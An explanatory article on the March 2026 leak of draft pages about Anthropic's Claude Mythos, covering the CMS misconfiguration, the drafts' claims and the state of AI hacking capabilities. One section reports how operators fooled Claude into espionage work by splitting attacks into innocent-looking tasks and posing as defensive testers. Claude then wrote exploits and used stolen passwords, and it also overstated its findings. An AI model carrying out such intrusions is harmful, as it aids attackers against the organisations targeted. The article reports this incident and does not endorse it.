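# The March 2026 leak that revealed Anthropic's Claude Mythos

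## Anthropic, its models and the cybersecurity worry before March 2026

Claude Mythos is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code, from the American AI company Anthropic. The public learned of it on 26 March 2026, when the business magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft web pages about the unreleased model where anyone could read them. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it "a step change". The Fortune report, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), also quoted a draft in which the company warned that Mythos was far ahead of every other model at hacking. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had already been warning for several months that their models were becoming useful to attackers.

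### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic sells its models under the name Claude, mostly to companies. Businesses make up roughly 80% of its trade, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Shah, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 debuts as Anthropic targets 'vibe working' shift*). Customers use Claude through a chat website, the programming tool Claude Code, or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Because Anthropic does not share the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, it can monitor how people use Claude and ban those who misuse it.

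Before the leak, Anthropic's models came in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. The strongest model was Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale on 5 February 2026. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens that customers sent to it and $25 per million tokens that it generated. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word.

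The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. Its *Claude Opus 4.6* page ranks the model second of the 155 the group was tracking at the time of release. Opus 4.6 scores 156 on the index and an OpenAI model from December 2025 scores 157, so a wide lead over all competitors would have been new for a Claude model.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a defect in software that lets someone do what the designer meant to prevent, much as a defect in a lock's design might let someone slide back the bolt of every lock of that design with a bent wire. It is called a zero-day vulnerability while the software's maker is unaware of it, because the people who could repair it have had zero days to do so. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, like the bent wire and the knack of moving it. A patch is the repair the maker sends out after learning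 of the flaw, like a replacement part for the lock.

A software patch protects only the users who install it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use "N-days" for flaws that have a patch not everyone has installed, and "patch gap" for the delay before everyone installs it. They consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because attackers can take the patch apart to find the flaw it fixes.

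Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in software, so the skills and tools for finding them are dual-use, meaning they serve both sides. A defender can report a flaw without exploiting it, while an attacker has to both find the flaw and exploit it. An AI model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them therefore helps defenders more than attackers, at least if the defenders patch promptly. Much of the argument about Claude Mythos is about whether defenders still had that advantage.

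### Attackers were already using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and spent the next ten days tracing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, though Fortune's later description of a campaign "to infiltrate roughly 30 organizations" is easy to misread as meaning that all 30 were breached.

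The human operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was taking part in defensive tests. Claude then mapped networks, searched for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the extracted data by intelligence value. In one sequence Anthropic documented, Claude ran for one to four hours, and then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign.

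Claude frequently overstated its findings, and some of the login details it reported did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. This is worrying because other groups could do the same. The account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company can see only what people do with its own models.

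### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also predicted that its models would soon cross the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It made the prediction in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at that level.

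On 5 February 2026, the same day Opus 4.6 appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. It defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

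OpenAI had set a pass mark on each of three tests. The first is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. The second, CVE-Bench, requires it to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The third is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, though it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and scored only slightly higher on CVE-Bench, 90% against 87%. OpenAI said the earlier model had fallen short on consistency, which matters to an attacker who wants to strike many targets without being noticed.

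OpenAI applied the High capability label to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could no longer rule that capability out, but it did not assert that the model had it. None of the three tests includes defenders who fight back, and the company regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment, supports that reading. It found the model strong on narrow, well-defined tasks, but the model completed none of the longer attack scenarios in the firm's benchmark.

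Even so, the rating changed how OpenAI sold the model. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that paying ChatGPT users got it for everyday programming, but that OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate it at scale. OpenAI limited the riskier security uses to vetted professionals and set aside $10 million in API credits for developers working on cyber defence. GPT-5.4 Thinking later became the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied similar safeguards.

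### Opus 4.6 and the search for unknown flaws

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 more openly, making it generally available at once and relying on monitoring, with six new "probes" that read the model's internal activity as it writes and flag possible misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, compared the two launches and judged OpenAI's more cautious. Seven weeks later, the leaked drafts showed that Anthropic was planning a restricted release of its own.

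Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source production code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the affected programs included Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, and OpenSC, which handles smart cards. Logan Graham, who leads the team, told reporters that the researchers gave the model only a goal and let it choose its methods. Anthropic called the ability dual-use.

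Some programmers thought the announcement was advertising. Willison (2026) reproduced a reply from Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who thought they were wrong to mock it. Ptacek argued that hunting for flaws may suit language models better than any other kind of software engineering, because flaws follow patterns, many examples are public, and a tool can immediately show the model whether an attempt has worked. He also saw no reason to suspect companies of faking results when they could afford to get real ones.

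A month later, sceptics had firmer evidence to consider, because this time an outside organisation assessed the findings. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described two weeks in which Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox web browser. It found the first flaw in twenty minutes. Researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Not all of the reports concerned security, but the exercise uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

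The same team then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage.

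They added that the gap was unlikely to last very long. When they published that forecast on 6 March 2026, Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version of Claude Mythos for ten days, so the forecast may have been less speculative than it looked.

### System cards and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Most of what the public knows about the abilities of such models comes from the companies that build them. A system card is a developer's published report on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the tests found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, with chapters on honesty, resistance to misuse, hacking ability and help with biological weapons. Outside testers provided some of the evidence, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and decided what to publish.

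The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls it the first framework of its kind and says 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

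Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces regular Risk Reports and a published list of nonbinding safety goals on which the company will grade itself. GovAI preferred candour about these limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

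Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for hacking, and this omission is its most important feature for the Mythos story. The policy lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage, and the automation of research. OpenAI's framework did have a hacking threshold, and OpenAI had just acted on it. Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos from general sale, largely because of its hacking ability, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company made such choices case by case, and its main safety policy would not have prevented a general release.

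### Timeline

- **24 February 2026.** Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos available to its staff. It had first held a 24-hour review, a step it had never taken before, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.
- **26 March.** Fortune reported that the draft pages were publicly readable, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.
- **27 March.** Shares in cybersecurity companies fell.
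- **31 March.** The source code of Claude Code leaked.
- **7 April.** Anthropic officially announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card. It offered access only to selected organisations for defensive security work, through a programme named Project Glasswing.
- **9 June.** Anthropic released the first Mythos-class model, its term for models with abilities at the level of Mythos Preview, to the general public.

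## How unpublished files became publicly readable

Anthropic kept the text, pictures and documents for its website in one central store. Until the evening of 26 March 2026, anyone who knew how to send the store a request could read unpublished material without a password. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, called the exposure a significant security lapse.

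### From upload to public address

A content management system (CMS) is software for storing and publishing a website's pages, images and documents. It lets staff write a post, add a picture and set a publication date without editing the site's code. Anthropic used an off-the-shelf CMS from an outside supplier.

When an employee uploaded a file, such as a banner for a blog post, the CMS treated it as public unless the employee changed a setting to make it private. The CMS typically also gave the file a web address immediately. The file went into the same central store as everything already shown on the website. Because the store did not require a login, a stranger with some technical knowledge could list its files and download them, including files that no page on Anthropic's site displayed.

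Anthropic did not name the supplier. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a reconstruction on the personal blog iter.ca, identifies it as Sanity, a company that sells CMS software, based on image addresses on Anthropic's site. If that is right, Sanity's public manuals provide some of the detail, including that files and text follow different rules.

Files are public by default. According to Sanity's *Asset visibility*, anyone with a public file's address or identifier can view it. The text of a page is kept in a "dataset", a database of the site's documents, and a single setting controls whether all of it is public or private. Sanity's *Datasets* explains that anyone can query a public dataset, while querying a private one requires a token, which works like a password for programs.

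Sanity explained in a reply to a customer that people without a login cannot see drafts, even in a public dataset. The Mythos post was still readable. According to iter.ca, this was because Anthropic had "published" it inside the CMS but had not yet set up the website to build a page from it. Fortune and Anthropic both called the post a draft, meaning that the company had not released it, but in the CMS it was probably a published document, so the protection for drafts did not apply. Staff could easily have believed that the post was hidden, since it appeared nowhere on the website.

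### "Not linked" is not "not accessible"

A bakery's website might link to a price list named prices-2026.pdf. If the owner uploads prices-2027.pdf in November, planning to add the link on 1 January, customers who click around the site won't find the new file, because no page links to it. But a customer who changes 2026 to 2027 in the address bar will get next year's prices, because the server checks only whether the file exists. To prevent this, the owner would have to set the server to refuse anyone who had not logged in.

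In September 2018, Guilherme Rambo, a writer for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, found unreleased Apple marketing images by guessing their web addresses. He reused the address pattern from Apple's previous event and guessed the names of the new devices, according to the technology publisher Packt.

Anthropic's store was more exposed than the bakery's because the public could search it, so a visitor did not have to guess file addresses. It was as if any customer could get a list of every file the bakery's owner had uploaded, with the address of each.

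### What was in the store

Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge and Roy Paz of LayerX Security, both security researchers, found the material separately. Pauwels assessed it at Fortune's request and concluded that the store held close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had never published on its news or research pages.

Not all of the files were sensitive. Many appeared to be banners, logos and other images that Anthropic had discarded or never used in past blog posts, and there were also PDFs and audio files. The draft announcement of Claude Mythos was by far the most important item, but Anthropic seemed to have meant to keep several others private too.

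One of the files was a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for the chief executives of large European companies. Nolan reported that the document describes a two-day "intimate gathering" at an 18th-century manor, now a hotel and spa, in the English countryside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. The guests, whom the document does not name, would hear from lawmakers and policymakers about how businesses are adopting AI, and would try unreleased Claude features. Anthropic said the retreat belonged to a series of events it had held over the past year. Fortune presented it as part of the company's effort to sell to large corporate customers.

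Another file was an image whose title described an employee's "parental leave". Fortune reported only the title, so the image may have been innocuous. But an image for internal use was in the same public store as the company's logos, which suggests that at least some staff did not realise the store was public.

### Closing the store

Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March. Anthropic then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it, and Fortune published its two reports at about 10.25 that evening, New York time.

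The first fix may have been incomplete. A blogger at iter.ca, checking whether the leaked text was genuine, found that the Mythos post had been removed from the CMS but its earlier versions were still there. Sanity keeps old versions of documents, by default for a year on large corporate accounts, and anyone who can read a document can also read its history. According to iter.ca, this applied to every post in Anthropic's CMS, so an outsider could also have compared successive versions of Anthropic's published posts. The blogger emailed Anthropic at 10pm on 26 March, got a reply nine minutes later, and found the next morning that the company had blocked all access without a login.

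This is one person's account, and it gives no time zone for the email. It does not necessarily contradict Fortune's, since Anthropic could have closed the route Fortune had described to it and missed a second one. If the account is accurate, people could still retrieve the text of the Mythos post at about the time Fortune reported the post's existence.

Files can also remain publicly readable after they are made private. Sanity warns customers that its delivery network, the servers that keep copies close to readers, may keep supplying the old copy for up to 30 days, so it advises them to make sensitive files private before uploading them. It is not known whether any of Anthropic's files remained available this way.

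### How long the files were open, and who read them

The best clue to how long the files were open is the CMS record for the Mythos post, which Anthropic created on 13 March and last edited the same day, according to iter.ca. If the store was open throughout, the post was readable for 13 days before Fortune raised the alarm, but nobody has shown that the store was open that whole time. The date applies only to that post, and images left over from older blog posts could have been open for much longer.

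It is also unclear who else looked at the files. Besides Pauwels and Paz, someone using the name M1Astra posted a copy of the Mythos announcement online, and the iter.ca blogger worked partly from it. The blogger suspected that someone had been monitoring the CMS for new content, which is possible because its software offers a live feed of changes. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could have done the same without telling anyone. Anthropic may have server logs that would settle the question, but it has not published any.

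This uncertainty matters less than it would if customer records had been stolen. The most valuable material in the store was news, and Fortune published the main points within hours of contacting Anthropic. Someone who found the Mythos post earlier would have had up to two weeks' warning of an announcement that moved share prices, but could not have used the post to run the model.

### What "human error" explains

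Anthropic told Fortune that "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" had made the drafts accessible, and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the problem was unrelated to Claude, Cowork or any of its other AI tools. Fortune had reason to ask about AI, because Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its software development with Claude, and several technology companies had recently had trouble with AI-written code or AI agents. Nothing in the public record contradicts Anthropic's denial, and a default setting that makes files public is enough to explain the leak.

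The company also played down the contents, calling them "early drafts of content considered for publication" that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Neither of Fortune's reports mentions anything of that kind among the files, and a website's CMS is an unlikely place to find it. The phrase "early drafts" is less convincing, because it hardly describes an image about an employee's leave, and the denial does not mention employee data. The phrase does fit the Mythos post, although that already had headings and a publication date.

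"Human error" could mean that employees forgot, file by file, to mark confidential material as private. The security professionals who examined the data for Fortune described the problem roughly this way. Such slips are almost inevitable when the default is public. If a company uploads 100 confidential files and its staff remember to change the setting 99% of the time, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of exposing at least one file. These figures are invented, but they show why blaming the person who forgot explains very little.

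People are also unlikely to notice such a slip. When files are public by default, a web page looks normal even if an employee forgets the setting, and the company learns of the mistake only when an outsider reports it. With a private default, forgetting the setting would stop the page's picture from loading, and someone would soon complain.

The other possibility is that whoever set up the CMS made a single mistake and left the whole dataset open to requests without a login. Anthropic's phrase "CMS configuration" fits this better, as does iter.ca's account of the repair, in which the company closed everything overnight, apparently with one change. Anthropic also seems not to have needed the open access. Sanity allows it so that a visitor's browser can fetch content directly from the CMS, but iter.ca found that Anthropic's own server fetched the content and built the pages. A server can log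 in, so Anthropic could have closed the dataset long before without affecting visitors.

If Sanity was the supplier, it shares some of the responsibility, because it chose to make datasets public by default and offers private ones only as a paid feature. Customers can make files private in Sanity's Media Library, but files stored in a project's dataset are always public, even when the dataset itself is private. If Anthropic kept its files in the dataset, no employee could have protected them by changing a setting, and the mistake was uploading confidential files there. Fortune's experts described a private setting, which suggests that Anthropic used the Media Library, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

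Other systems can restrict access to a file until its page is published, which is what most people assume "draft" means. The British government stores files for its websites in a program called *asset-manager*, which lets publishers limit access to a draft file to particular users or one organisation. This protection can also fail, because it depends on the publishing software marking the file as a draft when sending it to *asset-manager*.

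"Human error" is probably a true explanation but an incomplete one. Somebody at Anthropic left a setting unchanged or never learned that it existed. The company also had no check that caught the resulting exposure, though an employee could easily have tested for it by trying to read an unpublished post without logging in.

### Similar leaks at Apple and elsewhere

Fortune compared the exposure with two leaks from Apple's website. In September 2018, hours before Apple launched that year's iPhones, the website Allthings.how found their names in links to phone cases in Apple's sitemap, a public file that lists a site's pages for search engines. Lovejoy (2018) could not find the names in the copy of the file that Allthings.how downloaded afterwards, and supposed that Apple had replaced the file after Allthings.how took its screenshot (*Apple website leak confirms all three 2018 iPhone names;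 512GB storage option*).

The second leak came in November 2025, when Apple launched a new web version of its App Store and forgot to switch off source maps. Source maps translate the compressed code a browser receives back into the programmers' original code, which helps them find bugs. A user downloaded the code and posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing software. GitHub had removed it by 8 November. The mistake exposed only the front end, the part of the site that runs in a visitor's browser, as Mendes (2025) explains in *Apple accidentally leaks new web App Store front-end source code*. Fortune, however, wrote that it had exposed the site's "entire internal code". Mendes saw no immediate risk to security or privacy, and AppleInsider called the leak a harmless rookie mistake.

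The 2018 leak is the closer parallel to the Mythos leak, because in both cases a company put product news on a public server before announcing it and relied on nobody looking. Apple's leak revealed some product names a few hours early, while Anthropic's revealed a full draft of its announcement twelve days early. The App Store leak is more like the exposure of Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, which Paz told Fortune (2026) also looked like human error.

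Besides Apple, Nolan mentions earlier exposures of unreleased images and game material from Epic Games and Nintendo, internal Google documents at public addresses, and data about Tesla vehicles on badly configured servers belonging to other companies. These cases show that the mistake is common, even among companies with large security teams, but they don't show how often companies avoid it, because nobody reports on a CMS that kept its files private.

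In July, Anthropic faced another complaint about exposed web pages. *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) reported that users' Claude chats and creations were appearing in Google search results.

Exposed files may also be getting easier to find. Nolan pointed out that AI programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, can search a site automatically and spot patterns in file names that a person might miss. The iter.ca blogger asked Claude to try requesting content from Anthropic's CMS, and Claude retrieved it. The blogger already knew there was a leak, so this is weak evidence that AI would have discovered it unprompted, but it does show that Claude could do much of the technical work of confirming a suspected leak.

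## What the drafts said and what Anthropic confirmed

After Fortune's reports appeared, people quoted Anthropic on Claude Mythos from both its unreleased draft announcement and a short statement that a spokesperson gave Fortune on 26 March. The strongest claims about hacking come from the draft, while the phrase "step change" comes from the spokesperson. Commentators added their own inferences, and a few websites published a figure for the model's size that nobody has traced to Anthropic.

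### The draft announcement

The public knows the draft mainly through Nolan, who read it for Fortune and quoted from it. Pauwels and Paz, the researchers who found the files, also reviewed it. Alleged copies were online by the next day, and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that they matched Fortune's reporting. Anthropic answered questions about the text without disputing that it was genuine, so the quotations are probably accurate.

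Anthropic wrote in the draft that it had finished training Claude Mythos, "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The model belonged to a new tier above Opus and got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Neither Nolan nor The Decoder reported any scores or named the tests.

The draft's most alarming sentence is about hacking. Several reports quoted parts of it, but Gold and Lyngaas quoted it in full in *Anthropic’s next model could be a ‘watershed moment’ for cybersecurity*, a report for CNN. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was, for the moment, "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It saw the model as a sign that many more would soon follow, able to exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The warning is therefore mostly about the models that would come next, whoever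 built them, rather than about Mythos's lead.

Because of that forecast, Anthropic planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code before "the impending wave of AI-driven exploits" arrived. According to The Decoder, the first customers would evaluate the model's uses in cybersecurity, and Anthropic would then gradually widen access through its API. The company also wanted to learn about near-term hacking risks that its own tests might miss, and to share the results with defenders.

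This head start gives defenders extra time only if attackers can't already get a model comparable to Mythos elsewhere. The plan also assumes that the lead is temporary, because if nobody else were close to building such a model, Anthropic could keep it from attackers by not releasing it. If competitors needed six months to catch up, a browser maker with early access could use those months to find and patch flaws that attackers would otherwise find first, though its users would still have to install the patches.

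Cost, as well as danger, was a reason to go slowly. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be very expensive for customers too. It was trying to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

### What the spokesperson confirmed

When Nolan asked about the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson said a new general-purpose model was coming, with "meaningful advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. A small group of early access customers was testing it, which the spokesperson called standard industry practice. The spokesperson said Anthropic was being "deliberate" about the release because of the model's strength, and called the model "a step change and the most capable we've built to date".

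The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | Draft announcement | Spokesperson, 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Training finished | "Developing" the model, with customers testing it |
| Name | Claude Mythos in one version, Capybara in another | None |
| General ability | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 | "Meaningful advances" and "a step change" |
| Hacking ability | "Far ahead of any other AI model" | Advances in cybersecurity, with no comparison to competitors |
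| Models still to come | A wave of models that would outpace defenders | Nothing |
| Purpose of early access | A head start for defenders | Testing |
| Cost | Very expensive to run | Nothing |

On 26 March, Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, that outside customers were already using it, and that it was better at cybersecurity than earlier Claude models. The spokesperson neither repeated nor denied the drafts' claims that the model was far ahead of every competitor at hacking and that a wave of such models would outpace defenders. Someone who read only the statement would have expected an unusually strong new Claude model and a careful launch, but found little about danger.

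The two accounts of training probably differ less than they seem to. A company that has finished training a model can still say it is developing the model while it runs tests and builds safeguards. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, which fits the draft's claim that the main work was over.

Some later reports overstated what Anthropic had confirmed. Quartz wrote that the company had confirmed it was testing a model called "Claude Mythos", but the spokesperson's quoted words do not include the name. This is a minor slip, since the spokesperson was answering questions about a draft that used it. Quartz also wrote that the leaked documents described "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". Nolan had used that phrase, outside quotation marks, to summarise the draft, so it may not be Anthropic's wording.

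### How "step change" changed its meaning

The spokesperson called the model as a whole a "step change", a term for a sudden jump rather than steady improvement, but gave no measurement. The spokesperson also said it was the most capable model Anthropic had built, which compares it only with the company's earlier models. AI companies can say this about most of their new flagship models, so "step change" was the more informative claim, though it was also vaguer.

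Other writers soon attached the phrase "step change" to particular abilities. The Decoder's first short report described a step change in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. About a week after the leak, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, that Anthropic believed the model offered "a step change in cyber capabilities". Anthropic may well have believed this, but the spokesperson had not said it. Mowshowitz's wording combines the spokesperson's phrase with the draft's claim about hacking.

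### What Anthropic was telling officials

Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios attributed its wider account of the coming models to unnamed AI and government officials. One source briefed on the models thought a large attack could come that year.

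If Axios was right, Anthropic was more alarmed in private than its spokesperson had sounded in public. On 10 April, Fortune (2026) cited Axios as reporting that Anthropic had alerted officials at least a month earlier. That would put the first warnings before the leak, and probably before 13 March, when Anthropic created the Mythos post in its CMS. The company would then have been making the argument to people who were not its customers, at a time when it did not expect the public to see the draft, which makes it less likely that it was just keeping its story consistent after the leak.

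This evidence is second-hand, but Anthropic's later conduct supports it. When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said it had formed the programme because of abilities that it believed "could reshape cybersecurity". According to Fortune, the announcement also mentioned briefing the government. So within twelve days the company was publicly making an argument close to the draft's.

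Nobody outside Anthropic knows why the first statement was so much milder. The press office was replying to a reporter on the day of the leak, and may have avoided repeating claims that the company had not finished checking. Anthropic was also trying to play down the leak that evening, and repeating that its new model could help attackers outpace defenders would have made the leak seem more serious. Anthropic did not respond when CNN later asked for comment.

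### What a draft can prove

Nolan described the Mythos post as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date, and inferred that it was part of a planned product launch. So someone had already written the claims up as an announcement and entered it in the CMS.

Other details fit the company's description of the files as "early drafts". The Decoder found two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. In the Capybara version, somebody had replaced the name in the title and main text but left "Claude Mythos" in the subtitle. Both versions gave the same explanation for the choice of name.

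"Early" is therefore a fair description of the wording, but it does not mean that Anthropic doubted the substance. The draft is good evidence of what the company was considering telling the public, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do, because Anthropic was describing its own product and the reported passages contain no results that an outsider could check. The comparison with "any other AI model" needs particular caution because Anthropic presumably could not test its competitors' unreleased models.

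The draft's admissions that the model was very expensive and not ready for general release are probably true, because a company gains little by telling customers such things. The hacking claim is harder to judge. Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate it, because it advertises the model's power, and a reason to understate it, because it might worry customers and regulators. Only tests could settle the matter, and the public had no test results on 26 March.

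A draft is also poor evidence of what the company had decided. Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team told Axios in April that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). He said the company had tested the model internally and with a very small outside group, and had decided how to launch it after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback. This does not strictly contradict the draft, which said "before any general release" without committing to one. But gradually widening API access does sound like a step towards general release. Either Anthropic's plans narrowed after it wrote the post, or the post described a plan that the company had never adopted.

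### What outsiders inferred

In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, said that Mythos had probably come from a larger pre-training run than earlier models, with similar post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and post-training then shapes how it responds to users. The draft supports part of this, because Anthropic described the model as larger than Opus, but the passages that Nolan and The Decoder quoted don't show how the company divided its effort between the two stages. Wildeford also thought it was too early to revise forecasts of AI progress.

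Wildeford suspected that cost, as well as safety, was delaying the release. Mowshowitz found this plausible but pointed out that a company with an expensive model can charge a high price and see who pays. A company short of computing power and a company worried about hackers might both limit access to a few customers. Anthropic gave both reasons in the draft without ranking them, so the slow release alone did not prove that the model was dangerous.

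Wildeford was less worried than some commentators that Anthropic was holding back a model it considered dangerous, arguing that the company does this with all its most advanced models. That is a fair description of the testing before any launch. But Anthropic had made Opus 4.6 generally available the day it announced the model, so the restricted launch in the draft was still a significant change.

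The security professionals who spoke to Gold and Lyngaas mostly discussed upcoming models. Shlomo Kramer, chief executive of the security company Cato Networks, expected the next OpenAI and Google models to follow Mythos, with open-source Chinese models a few months behind. He called the arrival of AI agents that carry out attacks "a watershed event in the history of cybersecurity". His company sells protection against such attacks, so his views should be treated with some caution. Still, it was reasonable to expect that other companies would soon have comparable models. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.3-Codex its "High" rating for cybersecurity, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training a new model, codenamed Spud.

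Evan Peña, of the security company Armadin, agreed that advanced models were good at researching vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and that AI was making it possible to exploit flaws almost as soon as someone discovered them. But Peña thought models lacked a human hacker's sense of which information in an organisation was most worth stealing, so an attacker using AI might break in faster but still need a person to decide what to take.

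Gold and Lyngaas also described an attack that shows what weaker models could already do. In January 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used several AI tools, including Claude, to hack more than 600 devices running a popular firewall program in over 55 countries. Researchers at Amazon Web Services found that the attacker had limited technical ability and had used AI to apply well-known techniques on a large scale. The case supports the draft's general worry, since AI let one unskilled person attack hundreds of targets. It does not support Anthropic's more specific prediction that AI could discover and exploit new flaws faster than defenders could repair them.

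### The rumour of 10 trillion parameters

Within two days of the leak, some websites were reporting that the new model had 10 trillion parameters. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size. *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026), a page on the news aggregator AInauten, credits the figure to the technology site Geeky Gadgets and adds that no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic supports it.

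An item by Smith on the website gentic.news attributes the same number to the leak. The site labels the item as AI-generated and lists YouTube as its only source. Nolan had read the draft, and The Decoder had compared its two versions, but neither reported a parameter count. Both quoted only Anthropic's description of the new tier as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models".

Both pages that give the number of parameters call the model "Claude Mythos 5". Nolan and The Decoder reported neither the number nor that name from the drafts. The shared name suggests that the two pages draw on the same original story, so they should not count as separate confirmations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing page now lists a later model called Claude Mythos 5.1, but this does not confirm the number of parameters. Anyone could have guessed that a 5 would follow Opus 4.6, without the inside knowledge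 needed to know the model's size.

AInauten compares the figure with about 1.7 trillion parameters for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which would make Mythos roughly six times as large. The GPT-4 number is itself an estimate, so the comparison does not support the rumour. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, so the rumour could be right, and outsiders would find it very hard to disprove.

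## A model tier above Opus: names, size and price

In the drafts, Anthropic called the new model "larger and more intelligent" than Opus and put it in a tier of its own, so even without a parameter count, customers could expect to pay more.

### What a tier is

A tier is a size and price class within a company's range of models. A shop that wants to sort customer emails by topic can use a small, cheap model, while a bank rewriting its payment software may want the best one at almost any price. A tier keeps its name as new models are released, as Opus did when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 one after another.

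A larger model generally costs more to run. A computer produces each token by doing arithmetic with the model's weights, so a model with twice as many weights needs roughly twice as much computing per token, and more memory to hold them. This is only a rule of thumb, because engineers can design a model to use only some of its weights for each token, and faster chips or better software make a model of any size cheaper to run.

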